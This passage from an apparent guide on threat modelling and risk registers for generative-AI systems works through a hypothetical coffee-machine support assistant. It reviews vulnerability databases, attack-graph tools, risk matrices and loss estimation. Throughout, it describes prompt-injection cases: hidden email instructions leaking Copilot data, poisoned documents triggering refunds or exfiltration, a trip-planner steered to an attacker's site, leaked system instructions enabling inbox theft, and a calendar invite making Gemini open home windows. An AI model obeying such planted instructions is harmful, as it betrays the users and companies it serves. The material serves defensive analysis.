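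This makes a clean scan less reassuring. Some scanners use the NVD's product lists to match flaws to installed software, and they can miss a flaw if NIST has not added its list. Teams that depend on less common AI components should also follow the suppliers' own announcements. They can also email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. The register should note who gave each severity score, since it is often the company that made the product.

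Both databases may change again. In August 2026, NIST published 30 questions about modernising the NVD and asked for answers by 13 October. CISA has a separate plan to improve the CVE programme, which nearly lost its US government funding in 2025. O'Flaherty notes that critics call the programme a single point of failure. A register with its own identifiers would still work if either service were lost, although the team would have to work harder to find out about new flaws.

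### Flaws in cloud services

Only the provider can patch a flaw in its hosted model or managed database, and it may do so without customers noticing. Providers traditionally gave few of these flaws CVE numbers, because the main purpose of a number was to help customers find and install an update.

Some large providers have since become more open. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November. Both cover only critical flaws, so a customer still can't assume that a service without a CVE has had no serious problems.

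In June 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, also known as EchoLeak, a flaw in its AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, it could leak company data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

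Customers may still have work to do after a provider fixes a vulnerability. Suppose the coffee-machine company learns that, for nine days, a fault in its provider's model service let other customers read some of the company's prompts. The team adds V-06 with "none" in the CVE field, a reference to the provider's notice, and the dates of the fault, and marks it as fixed by the provider. The company can then use its saved conversations to work out what the assistant sent during those nine days and which customers it needs to tell. Without the row, the team could easily assume that the provider's notice required no further action.

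### Prompt injection as a success rate

The EchoLeak CVE number covers one product and one way of getting data out of it. Closing that route does not make the language model immune to hidden instructions, and this general susceptibility is much harder to record.

CVE-2026-59822 is the same fault in every affected copy of LiteLLM, and upgrading removes it. Prompt injection, by contrast, works on only some attempts, and its success rate depends on the model version, system prompt, filters, tools and wording of the attack. A new model version may lower that rate, but no single patch brings it to zero.

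A low rate can still be dangerous because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 50 independent attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the chance is higher for an attacker who learns from failures and lower for one who repeats a message that the model reliably rejects. Loui describes hackers who also make repeated attempts on the models that help them break into systems, starting a new session whenever safeguards get in the way.

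It is also hard to show that a success rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 3%, about one in 20 tests of 100 attempts each would still produce no successes. Recording "tested, not vulnerable" in the register would therefore overstate the result.

### The LLM vulnerability database

In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) present the LLM vulnerability database (LVD), which they built to record these weaknesses. They needed a list of model flaws for ATAG, their tool for mapping attacks that spread from one AI agent to another, but found no equivalent of CVE for language models. MITRE ATLAS describes attack techniques but does not name the model versions on which they work. The LVD has 12 fields, and the table shows record 25.

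| Field | Record 25 |
|---|---|
| Attack procedure | Phantom Exfiltration |
| Description | One malicious file in a document store misleads the model when a user's question contains a trigger |
| LLM version | Llama3-Instruct 8B |
| Vulnerability category (from OWASP) | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Tactic (from ATLAS) | Exfiltration |
| Technique (from ATLAS) | RAG poisoning |
| Tool type | Connections to internal and external services |
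| Tool permissions | Read and write |
| Impact | Confidentiality |
| Attack success rate | 64% |
| Severity | Medium |
| Source | The research paper that describes the attack |

This is much more informative than a catalogue number. If the coffee-machine company's assistant ran on the same version of Llama, record 25 would show that an attack related to T-02 (hidden instructions in the help documents) had succeeded in about two-thirds of attempts. The fields for tools and permissions would help the team judge whether the researchers' set-up resembled its own.

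But the database is very small. In 2025 it had 44 records on 37 model versions, so at least 30 versions had only one record. The records came from three research papers and from attacks that Gandhi and colleagues carried out. A model with one record has not necessarily resisted other attacks, because nobody may have tried them on it. A team also cannot rank models by attack success rates when the rates come from different attacks and experiments.

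A more basic problem is how the database identifies records. Each record's unique key combines the attack procedure, the model version and the technique. It leaves out the tools, although Gandhi and colleagues cite research showing that agents with web access are more vulnerable than the same kind of model on its own. Tests of one attack on one model with and without web access would have the same key. The key also leaves out the system prompt and filters, which the database has no fields for.

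ATAG combines the model's record with facts about the agent. Under one of its rules, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes input from users, its model has a matching weakness, and it has no filter for that input. This usefully separates the model's weakness from the missing filter, which the agent's developers can fix. But the rule gives the filter too much weight, because adding one would remove the vulnerability from ATAG's results, whereas a real filter only reduces the number of attacks that succeed.

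### Three ways to record a model's weakness

The LVD represents one of three ways to put susceptibility to prompt injection in a register.

| How to record it | Who favours it | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a general type of weakness, with a CWE number | MITRE, which maintains CWE; OWASP, which maps its list to CWE | The number stays the same when the model changes | It does not show how vulnerable a particular system is |
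| As a measured rate for a model version | Gandhi and colleagues | A team can compare versions and set-ups | The figure applies only to the version, set-up and attacks in the test |
| As a permanent condition that controls have to allow for | The NCSC, judging by its advice on prompt injection | The controls don't depend on the model resisting attacks | Improvements and setbacks are easy to miss |

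MITRE lists this problem as CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside text from the developers' instructions. The number works well as a label for parts of a system that somebody can change. At the coffee-machine company, the code that copies delivery notes into the prompt could have its own vulnerability entry with this number. A search for CWE-1427 would then find every place where the team had recorded the same mistake. But the number would stay the same even if a new model version made attacks twice as likely to succeed.

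The case for measuring susceptibility to prompt injection is that it varies, so companies can choose a less vulnerable model or notice when an update makes things worse. Those who treat the vulnerability as permanent can point to the NCSC's view that current models do not inherently distinguish between instructions and data. If that is right, a company should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the assistant can do as a result. The NCSC was advising on design, not registers, but a row that someone can close only when the model becomes immune would clearly not suit that advice.

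Treating the condition as permanent is the safer basis for choosing controls, and measurements help check whether conditions have changed. A register can hold both outside the vulnerability list, where every entry should be something that somebody could fix. The team can write the permanent condition once, as an assumption that applies to the injected-instruction threats (T-01, T-02 and T-04), and keep the measurements in a separate list of tests.

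A test can have a stable identifier even though the weakness it measures keeps changing. Suppose TEST-01 is a fixed set of 200 attacks on the complete assistant, some typed into the chat and others hidden in manuals and delivery notes. The company's results might look like this:

| Run | Model version | Input filter | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No | 18 of 200 | 9% |
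| 2 | A | Yes | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| 3 | B | Yes | 11 of 200 | 5.5% |

The filter appears to help. Version B looks worse than version A, but with only 200 attacks in each run, a difference of five successes could easily be chance. The team should run more attacks before rejecting the new version. It should also record the exact model version for each run, because a provider may change a model without changing its name.

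Regardless of these results, the company should make the refund tool check company records to confirm that a refund is owed. R-004, R-009 and R-010 all depend on V-02, the tool's lack of this check. With the check in place, a customer who misled the assistant would still not get an undeserved refund, whether injections worked 3% of the time or 30%.

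## Which method finds more threats, and whether tables can show chained attacks

Finding out which method misses the fewest threats would require comparing each method's results with a complete list of the real threats to one system, and nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. In *ThreMoLIA*, a proposal for writing threat models with a language model's help, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) point out that there is also no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. Researchers have had to use substitutes, such as a published list of risks or expert opinion, and the same method can look good by one and poor by another.

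### Three methods on one system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*. They screened 337 papers, shortlisted three methods, and applied all three to a system that a small company built. The system reads emails and PDF attachments from customers and writes a market report for each one, using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

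The first method, the AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework, sorts assets into groups such as data and models, then lists threats to each group using STRIDE, Microsoft's six categories of threat. ADMIn starts from attacks and divides them by target: datasets, models or inputs. ThreatFinderAI starts from assets and looks up attacks on them in published catalogues. None of the three starts from vulnerabilities.

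Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues checked the results against OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks to LLM applications. One risk, vector and embedding weaknesses, did not apply to this system. The table shows the number of places where each method found each of the other nine. A place is either one of the four processes that use generative AI or a data flow into or out of one.

| OWASP risk | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
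|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Data and model poisoning | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improper output handling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Risks covered** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

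AIaaS missed prompt injection because its list of threats comes from older machine learning research, which deals with attacks such as reconstructing a model's training data. Adding one entry for prompt injection would fix this, and the framework would still start from assets. The difference in scores mostly reflects which threats each method lists, so it is weak evidence for starting from attacks.

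The second pass that NIST suggests would not have covered more risks here, because all three methods together covered only four of the nine, the same four as ADMIn alone. The extra passes would still have helped a team find more places to look. ADMIn found possible disclosure of sensitive information in three outgoing data flows, while AIaaS found it in the four processes.

The five risks that all three methods missed mostly concern where the model's components come from, what it has permission to do, and who relies on its answers. At the coffee-machine company, ten of the register's 14 rows depend on V-01 (the overpowered account) or V-02 (the unchecked refunds), both cases of excessive agency. A team that relied on any of these methods could have missed both weaknesses.

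The scores may be somewhat too low because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had to decide which OWASP risk each finding matched, and they left out unclear matches. They also studied only one system and did not count irrelevant threats, so a method could have produced hundreds of them without lowering its score.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on all seven measures, including expected effort. These ratings are first impressions, because the developers had not used any of the methods. One developer said the team would not have noticed on its own the risk of data leaking through cloud services. The developers said that templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticket system would make a method practical.

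### ThreatFinderAI and the healthcare experiment

ThreatFinderAI users draw their system in an ordinary diagram editor. The tool supplies 72 symbols for AI assets, such as training data or a prompt, so that software can read the drawing. Users also state which asset matters most and which of its properties they want to protect, such as confidentiality.

The tool then looks up the assets in a graph of threats compiled from MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency. For instance, if the drawing includes training data from an untrusted supplier, the tool can suggest data poisoning as a threat. Users decide which suggestions to keep, and the tool proposes controls for those. Although the process begins with assets, the threats all come from catalogues.

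In 2024, *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* reported a field experiment with the tool on a platform, still in development, for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Two cybersecurity experts, an AI security expert and a data scientist first analysed the platform without the tool, drawing on research and industry reports, and found 44 threats. The tool's graph contained 96, including all 44.

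Seven people with no cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool. The four experts reviewed their work and judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat: both data scientists, one of the two software graduates, and a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI.

The pharmacist's result is encouraging because it suggests that people without security training can recognise relevant threats when a tool shows them, which is easier than thinking of them unaided. Since the graph already contained every threat on the experts' list, someone who accepted every suggestion would have found them all, plus 52 others. Some of the others may be irrelevant, and some may be real threats that the experts missed. The experiment can't separate the two, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can prove the experts' list complete.

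Seven people are also too few to give a reliable success rate. If four succeed, the rate among similar users could plausibly be from 18% to 90%. Nobody attempted the task without the tool, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tool helped. The people who judged the answers had also written the list they judged them against.

The two tests of ThreatFinderAI seem to give conflicting results. Four of its users found every threat on the experts' list, but the tool missed five of the nine risks on OWASP's list. The tests covered different systems and also used different standards, so a team should ask what standard was used when a method is claimed to find "all" the threats.

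### A two-step attack in separate rows

These comparisons all count threats individually. Critics of tables object that real attacks combine several weaknesses, whereas each row lists only one threat, one vulnerability and one asset.

Suppose a supplier of coffee machines adds a line to its manual saying that any customer who quotes a certain code is owed a £200 refund. The company puts the manual in its document store without reading it. The supplier then buys a machine, asks the assistant about it and quotes the code. The assistant finds the line in the manual and sends a request to the refund tool. The register already contains both steps:

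| Row | Threat | Vulnerability | Asset | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-005 | T-02, hidden instructions in a document | V-03, suppliers can add documents without review | A-03, the help documents | The file enters the store |
| R-009 | T-02, hidden instructions in a document | V-02, the refund tool doesn't check whether a refund is owed | A-02, the refund money | The assistant requests the refund |

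The attack needs both vulnerabilities, but each row has space for only one. The lack of review (V-03) endangers the manuals (R-005), the refund money (R-009), the order records (R-007) and the saved conversations (R-008). But only R-005 lists V-03, so a manager who searches the register for it would see a risk only to the manuals, and could reasonably decide that reviewing suppliers' documents was not worth the trouble.

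The register also omits the order of the steps. If the company kept every outsider's instructions out of the store, R-009 would become impossible, but the register would still list it as open because nobody had fixed V-02. A careful reader could guess the connection from the shared threat and from C-03, the planned document review, which appears in both rows. With the Intel method, the team would have found the path during the analysis, but they would still need somewhere to record it.

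### How ATAG builds an attack graph

An attack graph shows which conditions make each step of an attack possible and what that step then allows. ATAG, the tool by Gandhi and colleagues, draws these graphs by extending MulVAL, an older program for analysing computer networks.

MulVAL works with facts and rules. A fact describes the system, such as "this agent can reach the internet". A rule defines what an attacker can achieve if certain facts are true, and that result can be a condition in another rule. The program keeps applying the rules until they produce no new results, and the chain of results forms the graph.

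Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on a trip planner with three agents. The first picks out the destination and dates from the user's request, the second researches the city, and the third writes the itinerary. The attack starts with an instruction in the request to prefer tips from a website that the attacker controls. Hidden text on that site recommends a "restaurant" at a location the attacker chose.

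| Step | What has to be true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first agent takes requests from users; its model is open to malicious links; nothing filters the requests | The first agent is vulnerable to prompt injection |
| 2 | Step 1 has succeeded; the first agent passes its output to the second; the second agent's model can be led to outside sites; the agent can reach the internet | The second agent fetches the attacker's page |
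| 3 | Step 2 has succeeded; the second agent passes its findings to the third; the third agent's model accepts the planted content; the agent writes the final answer | The traveller gets an itinerary that leads to the attacker's location |

The coffee-machine company's rows don't include the condition that an earlier step has succeeded. This condition also lets the software update the graph when the system changes. If the developers cut off the second agent's internet access and delete the fact that it has access, the second and third steps disappear from the graph.

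In the graph for the other test application, which answers email, the attacker first sends an email that tricks the application into revealing its instructions. That leak is harmful in itself, and the attacker can use what it reveals to write a second email that makes the application search the inbox for confidential messages and send back excerpts. ATAG's rules therefore include leaked instructions both as a possible end of an attack and as a condition for stealing the data.

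Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack path they demonstrated, but they had written the rules for those attacks by hand. The result therefore shows that ATAG can represent chained attacks, but not that it can discover unexpected ones. The graph omits any step that nobody has written a rule for, just as a register omits any threat that nobody has thought of. They demonstrated ATAG on two small applications and leave larger ones to future work.

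### ThreatForest's attack trees

Writing facts and rules takes time. ThreatForest, a system by Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026, *THREATFOREST*), automates more of the work. It reads an application's source code and uses language models to list threats, build an attack tree for each, and suggest controls. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller goals. The attacker must achieve some of these together, while others are alternatives.

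Leo and colleagues at AWS tested ThreatForest on seven sample cloud applications, including a generative AI chatbot, a healthcare analytics system and a travel booking service. It produced an average of 240 attack steps per application, in about nine minutes and for about $8. It listed exactly 12 threats for each application. Such different systems are unlikely to face the same number of threats, so the figure probably reflects ThreatForest's design more than the risks.

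A panel of three language models scored the output from 0 to 1, and a fourth could lower their scores but not raise them. The threats scored 0.63, the attack trees 0.64 and the controls 0.68. Matching attack steps to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue scored only 0.29.

That last figure means that the panel considered 29% of 1,683 matches defensible, not that ThreatForest found 29% of threats. ThreatForest matches each step to a catalogue entry with a small program that picks the entry with the most similar wording. In the chatbot application, it matched "scan chat-history table" to an entry on stealing passwords from chat messages, which the panel accepted. It also matched a step describing an insider's existing access rights to the entry "serverless execution", which the panel rejected because having access is not an attack technique.

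Leo and colleagues then asked the same language model to do the whole job in a single request, including naming the techniques. The model wrote only 87 steps per application, but the panel accepted 63% of its matches, so the wording comparison was probably the main cause of the low score. The 63% could be slightly too high because the panel used the same family of models. However, a model from a different family agreed with the panel on 12 of the 14 matches it checked.

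If a team copied ThreatForest's matches straight into its register, most of the numbers in the catalogue field would be wrong. The panel rejected more than half of the matches even for the chatbot, which did best of the seven applications. None of the scores shows how many threats ThreatForest missed, because Leo and colleagues had no independent list to compare its output with.

The trees also have a form of the problem that critics find in tables, because ThreatForest works on each threat separately. A stolen cloud account that could lead to both data theft and greater privileges appears in two trees, with nothing to connect them. Leo and colleagues suggest joining the trees afterwards. Diagrams keep the steps towards one goal together, but they don't by themselves connect one threat with another.

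### How well people read tables and diagrams

The best argument for tables comes from experiments on how well people understand them. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues gave participants a risk assessment as either a table or a diagram, and up to about 40 minutes to answer 12 questions. For one question, participants had to identify the worst consequence for data confidentiality that a cybercriminal or hacker could cause.

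The tables followed a NIST template, with extra columns for the impact, the asset and the controls. The diagrams used CORAS, a method that represents threats, weaknesses and assets as icons joined by arrows. The institute that designed CORAS drew the diagrams and helped check that the tables had the same content.

Each participant used one format in the first study and both in the second, with a different scenario for each format. Most participants were students, and some were graduates on a professional cybersecurity course. Recall is the share of the correct answers that participants found, and precision is the share of their answers that were correct.

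| Study | Participants | Recall: tables | Recall: diagrams | Precision: tables | Precision: diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Second | 83 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

People who used diagrams missed at least about twice as many correct answers as people who used tables. This surprised Labunets and colleagues, whose team included inventors of a well-known graphical method. They attribute the result to the way a table row already connects its contents. A reader who finds "cyber criminal" in one column can read across to the asset and the consequence, then look for the next row with the same name. In a diagram, the first answer is easy to find, but the reader has to go back and follow every other branch to find the rest.

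A reviewer asked whether the questions may have favoured tables, because table columns have headings, while the icons in the diagrams had no labels showing what type of element they were (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2018). In *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017) had tested this with 61 professionals, who averaged nine years' work experience. Each used a table, a diagram with icons, or a diagram with text labels. The labels brought precision almost up to the level of the table, but people who used the table still found more of the correct answers than either of the other groups.

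These results support using tables for everyday register tasks, such as finding which controls protect the order records. They don't settle the argument about chained attacks, because none of the 12 questions given to the professionals was about whether one attack makes another possible. Labunets and colleagues expect diagrams to do better on questions that people can't answer by looking things up and reading across, but they have not tested this.

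The experiments also measured how well people read risk assessments, not how well they write them. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi note that the evidence on writing is mixed, with diagrams doing better in some short experiments and longer studies finding mixed results or no difference. They argue that reading matters more in industry, because a few experts write an assessment and many other people have to use it. A register is also written by a few people and used by many, so a team could sensibly sketch attacks on a whiteboard and keep the results in a table.

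People often like diagrams, which is a reason to offer them. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) found that people need very little technical knowledge to accept attack trees that also show defences. But people can like a format without understanding it. In earlier studies by Labunets's group, participants rated visual methods as more effective even when non-visual methods worked about as well.

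### Linking rows and generating the graph

A team can keep its rows and have software draw the graph from them. The simplest way is to record each link, such as R-005 leading to R-009, but 14 rows have 182 possible links, and each new row adds more. ATAG's approach scales better because the team records what an attacker needs before each step and has after it, and the software works out which rows connect.

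This takes one new list of the positions an attacker can reach. These positions could be called footholds and numbered like the register's other entries. Two link tables then record which rows produce each foothold and which rows depend on it.

| Foothold | Description | Rows that produce it | Rows that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-01 | The document store contains an outsider's instructions | R-005 | R-007, R-008, R-009 |
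| F-02 | The attacker has read another customer's conversation | R-002, R-008, R-012 | R-015 |

R-015 is new. While filling in the list, the team asks what an attacker could do with somebody else's conversation. The attacker could learn how staff word promises of goodwill refunds, then write a more convincing claim. The team adds this as threat T-06 and links it to V-02 and the refund money. R-004 already covers customers who invent a story, but the employee who approves refunds is more likely to believe the better-informed claim, so control C-02 is weaker in R-015 than in R-004.

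A short query produces the arrows for the graph:

```sql
SELECT g.row_id AS first_row, n.row_id AS next_row
FROM row_gives AS g
JOIN row_needs AS n ON n.foothold_id = g.foothold_id
ORDER BY first_row, next_row;
```

It returns six pairs, including R-005 to R-008 and R-008 to R-015. Together these two make a three-step attack path that nobody had to enter. A supplier plants instructions in a manual, uses them to read a customer's conversation, and then claims a refund with what it learned. The manager who asks about V-03 can now follow the arrows from R-005 and see that reviewing documents would help protect the order records, the conversations and the refund money.

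The links also help when something changes. If the team later finds that a thief with an employee's password could add files to the store, it enters one row that produces F-01, and the software connects that row to R-007, R-008 and R-009. If the company starts reviewing documents, the software can list the rows that need F-01 for the team to recheck. It shouldn't close those rows automatically, because a reviewer can miss a hidden instruction.

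The table must make clear that an attacker needs both footholds when a row requires two, and that any one row is enough when several produce the same foothold.

There is some evidence that this works technically. The bachelor's thesis *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs* (Gerritse, 2026) extended a web application to display the same stored model as either a tree or a graph, and compared the two views with 36 people. ATAG shows that software can assemble paths from separate facts. But none of these experiments compared a team that used linked rows with a team that used rows alone, so the benefit for a register is reasonable to expect but has not been measured.

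The graph will also become unreadable if the team draws all of it, for example with 240 steps per application, as in ThreatForest's output. Labunets and colleagues expect both tables and diagrams to work poorly once they get very large. Drawing only the paths that lead to one asset or start from one vulnerability is more useful. For the refund money, the diagram would include at most nine rows, few enough to check by hand against the table.

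## How rows are scored and ranked

The coffee-machine company's register now has 15 rows, and the company can't pay for every fix at once. Most teams in this position score each row by rating how likely the event is and how bad it would be, each from 1 to 5, and multiplying the two ratings.

Ratings like these are ordinal, meaning they show order but not how far apart the levels are. Level 4 is more likely than level 2, but not necessarily twice as likely. In a footnote quoted in FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, NIST's risk assessment guide cautions that its likelihood is only a "likelihood score", not a likelihood in the statistical sense.

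### Two rows in two orders

Suppose the company uses these levels:

| Level | Likelihood (times a year) | Impact (cost each time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under £100 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | £100 to £1,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | £1,000 to £10,000 |
| 4 | 10 to 100 | £10,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | Over 100 | Over £100,000 |

The team estimates that customers talk the assistant into about 20 undeserved refunds a year, at £200 each. This risk, R-004, scores 4 × 2 = 8. About three times a year, a customer gets the assistant to show someone else's order, which costs about £2,000 to investigate and put right. This risk, R-001, scores 3 × 3 = 9, so it ranks first.

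A manager then moves the boundary between impact levels 2 and 3 from £1,000 to £2,500. R-001 drops to 3 × 2 = 6, and R-004 comes first with 8. The estimated annual costs are still £6,000 for R-001 and £4,000 for R-004.

The original scores of 8 and 9 were hardly more informative. R-004's two levels cover anything from 10 refunds of £100 to 100 refunds of £1,000 a year, a total of £1,000 to £100,000. R-001's levels cover the same range, and it scored higher only because 3 × 3 is more than 4 × 2. When each level is ten times the one below, adding the levels makes more sense than multiplying them, and gives both rows a score of 6.

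Labels from 1 to 5 also don't show readers how large the steps are. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 people were tested on risk matrices, grids with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Each likelihood level was about five times the one below, and people understood the matrix better when the labels grew at the same rate (1, 5, 25, 125, 625). A matrix did not always work better than a paragraph of text.

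### The Colorado threat scores

The students in the Colorado case used percentages for part of their score. Mejias and colleagues give the formula as impact × likelihood × probability of loss. Impact runs from 0 to 100 and draws on industry benchmarks. Likelihood is the estimated chance that the threat succeeds against the firm, and probability of loss is the chance that a successful attack severely affects critical operations. For theft of intellectual property:

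94 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 26.8

Sabotage came second, with a score of 74 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 26.6. If the students had put the likelihood of theft at 29% instead of 30%, theft would have scored 25.9 and sabotage would have come first. Nobody can estimate that likelihood to within one percentage point, so the firm should treat the two threats as tied.

The students kept only the top six threats, so a small change in one estimate could also have altered what they examined. A website outage ranked sixth with a score of 7.8, just ahead of software design errors at 7.4. If they had put the likelihood of an outage at 18% instead of 20%, it would have scored 7.1, and software design errors would have replaced it in the grid.

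The percentages make the scores look more exact than they are. The formula sets no time period, so 30% could be the chance of theft in one year or in ten. Impact has no unit, so the firm couldn't later compare a score of 26.8 with its actual losses.

### Cox's two criticisms

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analyzed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, and two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox also argued that the categories are no basis for dividing a budget between controls.

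His most serious charge is that a matrix can do worse than guessing. This can happen when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his example, a matrix with only two levels on each side. Take scales from 0 to 1 that divide at 0.5, and suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity:

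- A risk with severity 0.10 has frequency 0.65. The matrix rates it medium, because one of the two is high. Its true size, frequency times severity, is 0.065.
- A risk with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.40. The matrix rates it low, because both are low. Its true size is 0.14, more than twice as large.

On this line, every risk that the matrix rates medium is smaller than every risk that it rates low, so using the matrix to compare a medium risk with a low one is less accurate than choosing at random, which would be right half the time.

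Many registers probably have a milder form of this pattern. As Vatanpour and colleagues point out, organisations have usually dealt with the events that were both frequent and severe, so most of the remaining risks are frequent or severe, but not both.

Cox's other paper of that year, *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, is about a formula used to protect US infrastructure from terrorism. The formula multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the resulting harm. The Colorado formula has nearly the same structure.

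One of his objections is that the formula leaves out connections between its parts. Suppose the employee who approves refunds is off every Friday, and the tool pays all claims automatically that day. A false claim would then succeed on one working day in five. If a fraudster also makes a claim on one working day in five, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.2, or a successful fraud on 4% of working days. But a fraudster who has noticed the pattern will claim only on Fridays and succeed on 20% of working days. A different fraud that succeeds on 10% of working days would rank above this one when it should rank below.

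Cox also objects that nobody can add these scores together or use them to find the best way to spend a budget. In the coffee-machine register, seven rows depend on V-01, the overpowered database account. A team that works down the list by score might first pay for a fix that addresses only the top row, even if restricting the account would cost less and reduce the risk in all seven.

### The case for rough ranks

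Practitioners who use risk matrices mostly accept that the method is crude. OWASP tells teams they don't need to be "over-precise" about likelihood and that low, medium or high is generally enough. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) lists Cox's objections and warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but he finds matrices very effective for getting timely results from a workshop. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of matrices, acknowledges that people favour them when they have little or no data. Teams assessing generative AI systems are usually in that position.

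The Colorado scores support this defence. Five threats scored between 16.8 and 26.8, and the other seven scored below 8. Social engineering, the lowest of the five, would belong with the rest only if the students had overestimated it by a factor of two. The exact order means little, but most reasonable changes to the estimates would leave the same two groups.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood, using Canadian data. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as in his example. Risks within the "low" band differed by a factor of 1,000, which supports his complaint about poor resolution. But every infection rated medium posed a larger risk than any rated low. The researchers found reversals only after adding invented data points that fitted the same trend. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions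 but not determine them.

A team can sort the register's rows into three or four broad bands to decide which to examine first, and treat the rows within a band as tied. It should choose between controls by comparing what each would change. Wolters Kluwer gives similar advice on industrial safety: spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time checking that critical controls work.

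### Estimating losses in money

The alternative is to estimate how often an event will happen and what it will cost, then calculate a range of losses. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* uses ThreatFinderAI, the tool that suggests threats from a diagram, to do this for a law firm. The firm was considering a language model to draft objection letters from customer data and case files.

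The study assumed that the firm would remove personal details from prompts and check each letter, and looked at what could still go wrong. If the anonymisation failed, the firm could be fined for breaching data protection law and lose customers. If copyrighted text from the case files slipped into a letter, the firm could face a legal dispute.

For each outcome, the tool asked for the lowest and highest plausible number of events in ten years, the lowest and highest loss per event, and how confident the estimator was in those ranges. It then ran 100,000 simulations:

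1. It drew a number of events from a Poisson distribution, a standard way to model how many times something happens in a fixed period.
2. It drew losses from a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large.
3. It combined the two into a total loss, then reported the values at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles as the optimistic, expected and pessimistic results.

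The middle result is therefore a median, although the study labels it "expected". The table compares it with a rough check that multiplies the midpoint of each pair of inputs. All amounts are in Swiss francs.

| Outcome | Events in ten years | Loss per event | Midpoints multiplied | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 55,000 | 139,647 |
| Lost customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 750,000 | 1,822,151 |
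| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 125,000 | 292,027 |

The published medians are 2.3 to 2.5 times the rough products. The study also calls its results annualised, although its event counts cover ten years. A yearly figure should be about a tenth of the rough product, which would make the published medians 23 to 25 times too large.

The legal dispute shows that the crudeness of using midpoints does not explain the difference. If the firm expects an average of half a dispute in ten years, a Poisson distribution gives no disputes in 61% of simulations, so the median loss should be zero. The pessimistic result is 582,141 francs, nearly twice the cost of one dispute at the top of the range, even though the estimator was 95% confident that there would be no more than one. Using the highest number of events as the average would bring the rough products much closer to the published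 medians. The study does not explain how the ranges were turned into an average.

The error does not change the ranking. Lost customers are by far the largest risk in both columns, followed by the dispute and then the fine. The firm could reasonably act on this ranking, for example by asking customers to opt in to AI-drafted letters, as the study suggests. But it should not use the amounts to decide how much insurance to buy or to set a budget.

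The error is also an argument for using money, because anyone can find it by checking the arithmetic, which would be impossible with a score of 9 out of 25. However, the inputs are still guesses. The study acknowledges that there is too little data on AI risks to prove the estimates correct, and running 100,000 simulations cannot make up for that.

### Scoring how easy an attack is

Some researchers rate how easy an attack would be instead of guessing how often it will happen. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) studied "promptware", prompts that behave like malware. They sent a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in its title. When the victim asked one of Google's Gemini assistants about upcoming meetings, the assistant followed the instructions, in one case opening the windows of the victim's home.

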